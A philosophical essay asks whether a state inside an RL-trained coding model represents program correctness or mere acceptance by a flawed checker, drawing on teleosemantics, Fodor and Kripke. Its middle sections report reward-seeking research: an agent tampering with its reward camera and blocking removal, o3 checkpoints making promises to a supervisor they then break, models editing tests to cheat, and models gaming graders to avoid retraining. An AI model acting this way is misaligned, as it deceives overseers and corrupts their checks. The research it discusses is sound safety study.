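So far we have considered only selection by the training algorithm. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a longer chain, in which evolution optimised the human, the human optimised the gradient-descent algorithm, and gradient descent optimised the language model. The developers also chose the checker and kept it because its verdicts tracked correctness, and they would repair the length fault if they discovered it. They decide which models to keep partly by whether the code is useful. These purposes might carry over to the model and give S the function of tracking correctness.

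The checker plausibly has that function, which explains why we call the length fault a fault even though the program does exactly what its text specifies. But a function does not automatically pass from a selector to the thing it selects. Evolution gave animals a taste for sweetness because sweet things were usually nourishing. A rat can learn to press a lever for saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value. The rat's sense of taste still has a nutritional function, but it is much less clear that the rat expects nourishment when it presses the lever, since the taste rewarded the pressing.

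Millikan holds that new items can derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them. If the training set-up has the function of producing models that submit working programs, S may derive the function of helping a model do so, whatever the particular checker rewarded. But the set-up's own function comes from what the developers want, which raises the same problem as Whyte's improved checker. Two companies with different aims could give different contents to models with identical weights.

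The case for correctness is stronger when developers choose between finished models, because the people who use the code can find out whether it works. Suppose a company trains five models and releases the one whose programs give customers the least trouble. Payroll software that fails causes trouble for a customer even if it passed the tests. So if we hold acceptance fixed and change correctness, the company's choice may change, whereas the outcome inside the training run did not.

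Whether this choice gives S a function depends on how the five models differ. If only the released model has S, and S is why its programs work, then the company kept S because of correctness. But if all five have S and differ only in how clearly they comment their code, the company kept S along with everything else in the weights, just as Sober's toy kept the balls' green color. The choice also comes after training has formed S, so it could at most add to or replace a function that S already had.

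### Dretske's learning period and the teacher

In 1981, before he turned to functions, Dretske proposed that a symbol gets its content during a learning period. A teacher corrects a child who is learning "dog" until the child uses the word only when a dog is present. The information that the word carries at the end of this period becomes its content. After that, nobody corrects the child. If the child then applies the word to a fox, the child is wrong, because the word's content is already fixed.

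Training a model removes one of Fodor's objections to this. He objected that no principled line divides a person's learning from what comes after, but a frozen model has a last update. Another of his objections still applies fully. Suppose a child learns the word "dog" without seeing any foxes, but would have called a fox a dog if one had turned up during the lessons. The word was then reliably connected with dogs or foxes all along, and only the choice of examples concealed this. The length limit conceals the difference between correctness and acceptance in the same way. S went with both during training. Without the limit, which one it would have gone with depends on whether the model would have noticed that a long program was broken.

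One could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child about the fox, given what the teacher was trying to teach, but this answer has two problems. Fodor objected that a theory of content cannot rely on the teacher's intentions, because an intention is already about something, and the theory is meant to explain how anything comes to be about anything. This objection is less damaging for a coding model than it was for Dretske, because we might take the developers' thoughts as given and ask only what the model represents. The second problem is identifying the teacher. The checker issued all the corrections during the run, and it would have accepted the long broken program, which the developers would have rejected.

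A pupil may not learn what the teacher meant, even when the teacher's intention is clear. A child taught the word "dog" using only spaniels may think it means spaniel. Similarly, we may know what the developers wanted S to represent, but we would still have to show that training achieved it.

Dretske's later work suggests a change to the training itself. He discussed ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down towards oxygen-free sediment. If a bar magnet is held above them, they swim up and die. Dretske could not decide whether this was a mistake, since the magnets' function might be to indicate oxygen-free water or only magnetic north. He concluded that a creature could represent the more distant condition only if it could learn any number of new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of nearer signs could be what it represented instead. Developers could similarly keep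 replacing the checker during training with others built on different principles. No single checker's rule would then explain the whole history of rewards, but correctness would. "Whatever the current checker accepts" would also explain it, though, and philosophers still dispute whether Dretske's requirement solves the problem even for animals.

### Applications to language models

Philosophers who apply teleosemantics to language models have mostly asked whether the models represent the world at all or only patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models represent the world. To represent something in the world, they argue, an internal state must carry information about it and must have gained the function of carrying that information through a history of selection. Text can supply the information indirectly, because people write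 about the things around them. To find a suitable function, they distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it may serve by doing so, such as giving accurate answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence comes from the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model to fit human preferences. In their simplified example, judges choose the more truthful of two answers, and the algorithm makes the chosen answers more probable. They conclude that the algorithm selects internal states because those states help the model give true answers. More tentatively, they argue that next-token prediction can sometimes have the same effect. One network, trained only to predict moves in the game Othello, developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

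The preference example has the same structure as the coding model, with judges in place of the checker. If we hold a judge's choice fixed and change whether the answer is true, the algorithm makes the same update. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply, as Neander's antelopes suggest, that truth still contributed through the judges' choices. I think that reply is fair, but it shows only that training selected for truth as well as for the judges' approval. That hardly matters to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who want to establish that the states are about something beyond text, but it leaves open whether S is about correctness or about passing.

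Williams uses a counterfactual to distinguish the stages of training. In pre-training, the first stage, the algorithm rewards a model for predicting the next word in existing text. Williams argues that if the most likely continuation of a sentence were false, training would still reward the model for predicting it, so pre-training selects for probable text and not for truth. He thinks human feedback is different, because the evaluators reject false answers for being false.

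Williams's counterfactual causes problems if we apply it consistently. Suppose a checker compares answers about capital cities with a stored list, and Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków (Williams's example of a change in the facts) before anyone updates the list. Training would go on rewarding "Warsaw" even though the answer had become false. Human feedback can fail in a similar way. As Williams explains, developers commonly use the evaluators' choices to train a second network, which then supplies the rewards. Training would strengthen a false answer if this network scored it highly.

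Williams could say that human evaluators apply truth as a standard, whereas the people who wrote the training text were not judging the model's answers. A checker falls between these cases, because nobody judges the individual answers but whoever wrote the tests had correct answers in mind. Whether that is enough seems to me the hardest question for anyone extending Williams's argument to RLVR.

Williams also proposes an experiment in which researchers adjust a model's internal states to more closely match either the real pairing of countries and capitals or the pairings most common in text, such as Australia with Sydney. Whichever adjustment improved performance more would show which structure the model exploits. But researchers must first decide what counts as good performance, and Williams takes that from the training history. The two structures must also differ somewhere, as he notes.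 Correctness and acceptance do not differ on any draft that training allowed, so researchers would have to test S on drafts outside the limits, and then choose whether to score the results by the checker or by whether the code works.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues instead that language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. On its account, the internal features of pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their ratings of outputs. If all the raters believed some falsehood, they would reward answers that repeated it, which is a reason to say that the ratings select for agreement with the raters. A checker has no beliefs, but the same reasoning applied to it favours the acceptance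 content, or perhaps a content about what the test writers thought the right outputs were.

All three papers accept that fine-tuning rewards answers which people judge to be good. They disagree about whether that amounts to selecting for truth when the people are usually right. Since the 1980s, philosophers have disagreed for the same kind of reason about what a frog's visual system represents when the frog snaps at a fly.

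Others doubt that a borrowed standard of success is enough. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, observes that a frog which strikes at shadows goes hungry, whereas a language model has no such stake and gets its connection with the world from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to a similar worry that dependence on people explains how a model's states came to have content and does not show that they lack it. Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), questions whether a language model's functions could involve the world in the right way, and finds it odd that a marginal procedure like fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness has no bearing on whether its states have content. The complaint that fine-tuning is marginal would also be harder to press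 against RLVR, which accounts for much of what recent reasoning models can do.

In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because a model's training history is so unlike ours, its states may track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. None of these papers pursues this possibility. S might then represent a third property, one we have no word for, that happened to coincide with both correctness and acceptance while the limits were in force. Teleosemantics does not rule this out, and the training record would look the same if it were true.

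Because these theories rely on history, they can assign different contents to models that are now exactly alike. Davidson's example was Swampman, a perfect physical copy of a person formed by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Most teleosemantic theories imply that Swampman's brain states represent nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the corresponding result for language models, where a state that gets its content from preference tuning would lack that content in an identical model that never had the tuning. Similarly, the two runs that used R and c as rewards ended with identical weights, but S might represent acceptance in one model and correctness in the other. Both models would still do the same thing when each drafted its first broken program of 12,000 characters, so knowing which content S had would not help anyone predict whether either model would submit the program.

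## The model's present dispositions as the deciding fact

Models with identical weights would behave identically in any situation, so one might conclude that S has the same content in all of them, and that this content depends on what the finished model would do if it believed that acceptance and correctness diverged. Suppose the coding model has found out about the length fault and has drafted a 12,000-character program that it can tell is broken. On this view, S has the correctness content if it does not occur and the model goes on revising, and the acceptance content if it occurs and the model submits the program.

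Fodor's conditions also concern the model as it is now, but they require ranking its causal links, and two links can tie. The dispositional view requires only a fact about what the model would do, which researchers can look for by experiment. It doesn't depend on rewards that training never gave or on what the developers intended.

### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

A thought experiment in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) has much the same structure. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and an artificial agent receives the result as its reward. Everything the agent has observed fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number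 the camera captures.

The agent can separate the two hypotheses by holding a paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera. If the reward then goes to 1 while the box still displays 0.4, the first hypothesis is false. The agent would also learn that it can earn the maximum reward by keeping the paper there and stopping anyone from taking it away. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try this. They assumed that it would think of both hypotheses, that it would not start out strongly biased towards the box, and that it would give up little by running the experiment.

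In the coding model's case, the number on the box corresponds to correctness, and the number the camera sees corresponds most closely to the recorded reward. But the agent's experiment reveals what determines its reward, which is a fact about the apparatus, not about what the agent's earlier states represented. Someone who wonders whether her employer pays for hours worked or hours logged could find out by logging a false hour, but the result would not change what she had meant by "a full day's work" the week before. To weigh the two hypotheses, an agent must already represent both the box and the camera's view of it.

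Learning about the agent would require changing its beliefs instead of its surroundings. If it came to believe that the reward follows the paper, would it put the paper in front of the camera or leave the view clear? Cohen, Hutter and Osborne did not need to ask this, because they assume their agent plans to maximise reward. A language model that has gone through RLVR may not plan for reward at all.

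### Earning reward without representing it

Alex Turner raised this objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, also from 2022. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but it does not follow that the trained system wants reward or even represents it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats one of Turner's examples, a system that has learned to run a grabbing routine whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Rewards for picking up trash would strengthen this habit, which involves trash and grabbing but not reward. At the extreme, *Physics of RL* points out, a model could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment.

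Turner's objection shows that we cannot infer that a model represents acceptance just because training rewarded acceptance. The objection doesn't support correctness either, since a model can have a habit of submitting code that handles an empty list without representing acceptance or correctness. It also leaves open whether some models come to represent reward, and one model clearly can. Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the request and answered 4.

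In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris gave a more general account, the behavioural selection model. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI system that influences what the system does. Betley quotes their definition of a pattern's influence as the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for the system's actions. Training favours a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected. Among patterns that do equally well, the outcome depends on which ones the model was likely to develop in the first place.

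Several different motivations can do equally well in training. A model may want reward for its own sake. It may want something that depends on being selected, such as influence after deployment, and pursue reward as a means. Or it may have a collection of local habits that together score just as well. In ordinary training, a model that wants what its developers want is at some disadvantage, because real graders make mistakes that other models can exploit. The coding model's checker makes no mistakes within the limits, so wanting to write correct programs fits its training as well as the other motivations do. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" in a minimal sense, as a way of predicting outputs from inputs. It does not imply that any part of the network has the form of a belief or a desire. Someone who accepts this has a reason to care about dispositions, but might think there is no further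 question about S.

Part of this account has an exact form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average level T of a trait in a model's outputs obeys an equation that George Price worked out for evolutionary biology. If each output's score on the trait stays fixed, one training update changes T by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is an output's score on the trait and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. The covariance is positive when the update tends to favour outputs with high scores. Because acceptance and correctness coincide within the limits, training changes both traits by the same amount at every step.

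No output in training displays a disposition to side with the checker when passing it and being correct diverge. The disposition can still grow, because each update also changes how the model responds to prompts it never trained on. Researchers can therefore measure the same covariance on a separate set of prompts, as Soubki and colleagues did. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, added a user's suggested answer to each question, and rewarded only correct choices. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. In the condition where they were right half the time, a model that always followed them would have earned only half the available reward. The models became followers even though the reward distinguished correct answers from suggested ones, so researchers have to test a model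 to know its dispositions.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to such a test for graders. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. It treats as a matter of degree reward-seeking, the tendency to represent a grader and act on beliefs about what that grader rewards. "Grader" is broader here than "checker" and includes a learned network that scores outputs in training, the scoring program in an evaluation, and a monitor that watches a deployed model.

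The definition suggests testing whether a model's behaviour changes when we change what it believes about its grader. Stating the new belief in the prompt may not work, because a capable model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, a model treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model's weights, using about 4,600 invented memos, news articles and papers for each claim, all written as though the claim were true. The documents describe what the grader wants but never show a model acting on it, because the model being trained could imitate such an example.

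Most of the beliefs concern programming style. For instance, a Python program can build a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or step by step in a loop. Suppose a model reads that its grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users also like comprehensions and be trying to please them. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and it spoiled their first attempts. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law and started writing comprehensions. The shift was roughly the same whichever authority the documents described.

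They solved the problem by giving the grader an opponent. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and the users want loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Writing G for the grader, D for the opposing authority and f for the feature, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers not-f − rate of f when G prefers not-f and D prefers f

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both rates, so its effect on the gap would largely cancel out. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model might ignore both the grader and the users, weigh them equally, or fail to recall what it read.

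To check the measure on models whose loyalties they already knew, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model: one to please the users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. On comprehensions, for example, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over the users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training had moved it towards the users, but not far enough. That is plausible, but it means that how the gap changes from one version of a model to another is better evidence than its size in a single version.

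Højmark and colleagues' main results concern changes across four checkpoints (saved versions) from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They pitted the grader in turn against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become readier to obey whichever authority it read about. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks but uneven on some others, including a set of ordinary programming exercises.

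They then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of style. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and broke it.

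| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty accounts for most of its gap. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and decided to make a promise it was about to break. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

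Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RLVR to train two further models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models, or at least gpt-oss-120b, had learned something more general than one way to cheat.

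Other RLVR runs may not have this effect. vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, since the documents might simply have failed to influence the model, and they had needed many attempts to get their own documents to work. But their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, so the Olmo 3 result is a good reason not to assume that RLVR always produces it.

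### From the gap to the content of S

In the style experiments, the model's program can be equally correct whichever authority it follows, since a program can work with either loops or comprehensions. The gap therefore shows whose taste the model follows where correctness leaves it a choice, and a model that cared a great deal about correctness could still have a large gap. The conflict in the honesty experiment is more serious, but it is between keeping a promise and finishing a task.

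An experiment on the coding model would use documents about the length fault to teach two copies different things. One copy would learn that the checker accepts long programs whether or not they work, while the users want working ones. The other would learn that the checker rejects broken programs of any length, while the users care only about length. Researchers would then give each copy a long program that it could tell was broken. They would also have to find S inside the model and record whether it occurred. There are four possible results for the copy that knows about the fault.

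| | The model submits the program | The model holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| S occurs | Acceptance content, and the model wants to pass | Acceptance content, and the model wants working code |
| S does not occur | Correctness content, and the model wants to pass | Correctness content, and the model wants working code |

What the model does with the program determines the model's column, while the content of S depends on the row. Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results bear on what a model pursues. A model in the lower left cell would be thoroughly reward-seeking, but S would still represent correctness, although it would no longer be the state that led the model to submit. Similarly, someone who pads an expense claim usually knows exactly what she spent, and needs to know it to pad the claim convincingly.

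Even a record of S would not be conclusive, because S might represent a draft only as ready to submit. It would then occur with every submission, whatever the model believed about the program. The experiment also supposes that the model believes a program is broken but will pass. Such a model must already represent correctness and acceptance separately. The experiment relies on those representations having the contents we take them to have, and the dispositional view has not yet explained why they do.

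The results may also reflect changes that the documents caused in the model. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it, so testing the wire for current creates the current. Training on thousands of documents could similarly create the disposition that researchers hoped to detect. The training seems to have had some side effects, since the early o3 checkpoint broke its promise far less often after training on either set of documents than before, probably because both sets dwell on honesty.

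Højmark and colleagues reply that their documents never demonstrate behaviour and that the method mostly recovered the loyalties they had trained into their test models. They acknowledge that they did not compare the models broadly before and after the document training. When they repeated one style experiment five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell within four points of each other. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so this is little evidence of how a fresh set would affect the results. The comparison between checkpoints is more reliable, because a flaw in the documents could explain the difference only if it affected the late checkpoint more than the early one.

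Perfect documents would still leave a deeper problem, because learning about a divergence may change what a state represents. In a 1982 example from the philosopher Mark Wilson, an isolated people with a word for birds see their first aeroplane flying overhead and call it a bird. Had they first come across it on the ground with its crew living inside, they would have called it a house and denied that it was a bird. Neither reaction shows what their word had meant all along, since each depends on how they happened to meet the new case. Similarly, the coding model could learn about the length fault from a bug report or from a list of tips for getting high scores. If S goes with working programs after the bug report and with passing programs after the tips, the model's dispositions before it read either one favour neither correctness nor acceptance.

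A defender of the view can answer that some dispositions are more robust than this. If S tracked working programs however the model learned of the fault, it would be perverse to insist that S had really been about the checker. That seems right, and the late o3 checkpoint shows that a model can have a strong tendency that appears on more than one task. But robustness has to be established case by case, because in the experiments so far it varies with the setting.

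Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. A model may rely on its sense of what satisfies users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders when a coding task looks like its training. The dispositional view might give S the acceptance content when the prompt mentions tests and the correctness content when a customer asks for a payroll program. One could accept that S's content changes with the setting, but if the same internal state responds to the same features of a draft in both settings, it would be more natural to say that the model's aims had changed and S had not.

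A model may also seek reward only as a means. For example, a model that wants to avoid having its weights changed, and expects low scores to lead to changes, will follow the grader while the scores matter. Its gap may be as large as that of a model that wants approval for its own sake, and the definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. Researchers could try to distinguish them by using a further set of documents to instil the belief that nobody will act on the score. The first model would then have no reason to follow the grader, but the second still would. Researchers would learn why the model cared about passing, but both kinds of model need a reasonably accurate idea of which drafts will pass.

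### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If dispositions matter, it also matters which kinds of training produce them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for answering that question, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which researchers have so far mostly argued about in words. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

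Some arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets 10,000 attempts of practice. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each local trick gets only 100. A strategy that transfers perfectly between tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards, still benefits from all 10,000. Real strategies transfer imperfectly, so the advantage would be smaller.

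*Physics of RL* earlier analyzed a toy model with this result. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and each kind of attempt has its own success rate, which improves with practice. On a single task, reward-seeking takes over if it succeeds more often from the start or improves quickly enough to catch up. Adding tasks helps reward-seeking as long as what it learns transfers better than tricks specific to one task. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to dominate, and in the simplest version this relationship is close to a straight line on log-log axes.

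The toy model's author acknowledges that it makes some strong assumptions. One is that getting better at a task through local tricks does not improve the attempts that involve reasoning about reward, although a model that has learned to program would surely use that skill whatever its motive. One commenter objected that the toy model ignores the effort of learning a skill. If reward-seeking only works on top of local skills, it may be easier to improve those skills and skip the reasoning about reward. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over from task to task, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

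The arithmetic example matters for the coding model because doing the task correctly is a general aim, like passing the checker. Both apply to sorting lists, parsing dates and proving theorems, so varied training should favour either aim over a collection of local tricks. But if every checker is right about every answer the model can give, variety alone gives no reason to expect training to produce one aim rather than the other.

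One way of thinking might still lead to good answers more often than the other. Suppose a specification asks for "the matching names" without saying whether to sort them alphabetically, but a note elsewhere in the prompt does say. A model that wonders what the checker will compare might look for the note, while a model that thinks only about the names might not. The first model would then earn more rewards, all of them for correct programs. On other tasks, a model that pays careful attention to what the user needs might do better. Training could therefore make a model reward-seeking even if the checker never made a mistake, and rewarding correctness itself would have the same effect.

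## Whether any rule can choose the counterfactuals without circularity

Every theory so far has needed situations outside training to separate correctness from acceptance, and the answer can depend on which situations are used. S might accompany working programs when the model has time to test its draft on new inputs, and passing programs when it has just read the checker's source code. To say what S represents, we have to decide which of these situations counts. We can't base that decision on the content of S, because that content is what we are trying to find out.

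The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories describes an instrument with a similar ambiguity. The height of a column of mercury depends on both air temperature and air pressure, so people can use it as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. Someone who takes it for a thermometer will test it at constant pressure, someone who takes it for a pressure gauge will test it at constant temperature, and it does well on both tests. Which test is relevant depends on the owner's purpose, but a theory that explains where content comes from cannot presuppose a purpose.

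### Good conditions

One obvious rule is that a state represents whatever it correlates with in good conditions. Foxes pass for dogs at dusk or in fog, so excluding those conditions should leave only dogs. Fodor objected in 1984 that even if a state means "dog" in good light, the rule doesn't explain why it should still mean "dog" at dusk, when foxes cause it too. The state could just as well mean "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" at dusk, in which case nobody at dusk would ever mistake a fox for a dog. The natural reply is that the state has a single meaning that is harder to apply at dusk, but this assumes what the theory was supposed to show.

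With the coding model, the rule already fails to choose between "correct" and "accepted" if good conditions are those of training, because S occurs with correct drafts and accepted drafts alike. Millikan's Normal conditions have the advantage of being fixed by history, whether or not anyone would call them good, but they too held only within the limits. And even if S did mean "correct" within the limits, one could still say that it means "accepted" once the developers lift them, in which case no bug would ever lead the model into error.

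So the good conditions have to lie outside training, and Cohen explains that they are hard to specify because what counts as good depends on what one is trying to detect. Looking through a microscope is a good way to find out whether there is a paramecium in the room, but not whether there is an aardvark. For a model judging whether a program works, good conditions would include plenty of time and the means to run the program on new inputs. For a model judging whether the program will pass, they would include a look at the checker's code, where the length fault is visible. Given the broken program of 12,000 characters, S may not occur under the first conditions but may occur under the second. Each result would be a success by the standard used to choose the conditions. Hattiangadi's complaint about improved perception was a special case of this problem.

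Cohen adds that good conditions depend on what else the thinker believes. Someone who believes that aardvarks are invisible to the naked eye will not think "aardvark" when one walks in. Similarly, a model that wrongly believes the developers have repaired the length fault may treat its long, broken program as one that will fail, even if S is about passing.

### The nearest situation

Fodor wanted asymmetric dependence to do without good conditions, since it ranks a state's causes instead of relying on a situation in which only one of them operates. Boghossian argues that it needs such a situation anyway. Suppose that dogs, foxes and wolves all cause a state, and that the link from dogs is the fundamental one. Suppose also that dogs and foxes cause the state in some nearby possible situations, and dogs and wolves in others, but dogs alone in none. This pattern fits the claim that the fundamental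 cause is dogs and, equally well, the claim that it is some combination of dogs with one of the other two. Ruling out the combination requires a nearby situation in which dogs alone cause the state. Under the theory, a state then means whatever causes it in the nearest situation where it has a single kind of cause.

Fodor replies that his situations break psychological laws, whereas older theories treated their good conditions as possible. Boghossian grants the difference but thinks it does not help, because Fodor's theory now depends entirely on what "nearest" means.

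Fodor's answer compares two situations involving water and XYZ, its imaginary lookalike. For people to call only XYZ "water", the two liquids would have to become distinguishable, and people's disposition to use the word for the same kind of stuff as their local samples would also have to change. For people to call only real water "water", the first change would be enough. Boghossian objects that the first change may not be the same size in both cases. A slight alteration to the nose might let people smell XYZ without fail, while making real water unmistakable might take an upheaval in chemistry. The XYZ situation might then be nearer in physical terms. Fodor gets the result he wants only if the change in people's intentions counts for more than the physical changes, and a rule that gives intentions special weight relies on assumptions about content.

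Checkers make this objection concrete. To make correct programs the only cause of S, we would have to change the model so that it recognised every broken program it might draft. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can do this for programs in general. To make passing programs the only cause, we would only need to give the model a copy of the checker and make S follow its verdict. That is a much smaller change, so physical nearness favours the content "passes the checker". But it does so only because checkers take little computation to run, and it would do so even for a model that had always compared its drafts with the specification and never received any information about a checker.

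Boghossian also argues that nobody could recognise the right situation even after finding it. Almost anything can cause almost any thought in someone with suitable background beliefs. For example, someone who believes that she is in Australia and that no currawongs live there might see a currawong and conclude that it is a magpie. A situation in which only magpies cause magpie thoughts would have to exclude every belief that could lead to such a mistake, and there is no end to such beliefs. To check that a physical description of the situation excludes a belief, we must also know what having that belief consists of physically, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Researchers have more access to a model than to a person, because they can read its whole prompt and copy all its weights, but they would still need to know which beliefs the weights contain.

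### Changing the thing one measures

As the example of people seeing their first aeroplane suggested, a test may change the content it is meant to reveal. Hilary Putnam's lecture *A Theory of Reference* raises a similar problem for asymmetric dependence. Both soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". If pretenders stopped having this effect, the most likely reason would be that the word had changed its meaning. Real soldiers would then stop having the effect too, so the dependence would run both ways. Fodor could reply that people might instead have learned to spot every pretender, but Putnam thinks such a world would be very far from ours.

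A broken program that looks right is a pretender of this kind. Suppose researchers train the model further until broken programs no longer cause S. The training may have made the model better at detecting what S already represented, or it may have changed what S represents, and the resulting model would behave the same either way.

Changing the checker doesn't avoid the circularity either. Suppose the developers repair the length fault, tell the model, and find that S still occurs for long broken drafts. S is now false if it represents a draft as passing the current checker, but still true if it represents the draft as passing the original rule. Anyone who treats this result as evidence that S does not represent acceptance must already have decided which checker S would be about.

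### Plus, quus and a machine that breaks down

In 1982 Saul Kripke drew a similar problem about meaning in general from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out as a challenge from a sceptic. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

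x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. Everything she has done so far fits both functions. The sceptic accepts that her memory and arithmetic are perfect and asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

The original rule is related to correctness in much the same way. It agrees with correctness for every program up to 4,000 characters, is false of every program between 5,000 and 10,000, and is true of every longer program. Written out like this, it is as strange as quus, but nobody can dismiss it as a philosopher's invention, because it describes a real device that decided the model's rewards.

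An obvious answer to the sceptic is that the woman is disposed to say 125, not 5. Kripke first objects that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. Her dispositions therefore also fit another function, which gives the sum for numbers she could take in and 5 for the rest. A language model has the same limitation, because it has no disposition towards programs too long for it to process.

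Kripke also points out that people are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry a digit and her meaning is whatever function her answers fit, then she has not made a mistake but computed another function correctly. Suppose likewise that S regularly occurs for short programs that mishandle leap years. Its content, read directly from the model's dispositions, would be "correct, or wrong only about leap years", and S would be accurate every time. (In the running example the checker would have caught such programs, but training does not always remove a mistake.)

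One could appeal to what the woman would say under ideal conditions, with a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would say. The extra brain matter might drive her insane, or lead her to follow a rule like quus. If the ideal conditions include her carrying out her intention to add, she will give the sum, but the sceptic was asking what makes that her intention. Both problems also arise for the model. "What it would do with a larger network" has no definite answer, because that depends on how someone trains the added parts, and "what it would do if it pursued its aim perfectly" assumes a particular aim.

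Kripke considered whether a calculating machine could supply the missing fact. The machine too is finite and can break down, even though it seems to embody addition in its gears or circuits. If a gear slips and the machine gives 5 for 68 + 57, we say it has malfunctioned, because its designer wanted a machine that adds. A designer who wanted the gear to slip at that point would call the same answer correct. The machine's physical behaviour, including the slip, fits both descriptions, so no one can say which function it computes without deciding which behaviour counts as breakdown.

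Acceptance needs a standard, as correctness does, though usually a less demanding one. Kripke's argument counts against the view that acceptance is a plain physical fact and therefore the safer of the two contents. Suppose the length fault comes from a defective memory chip rather than from the checker's code, and the chip flips the verdict to "accept" whenever a long program fills it. The code as written would reject the broken program of 12,000 characters, but the machine accepts it. To determine whether that program passes the original rule, one must first decide whether the chip's behaviour is part of the rule or a departure from it.

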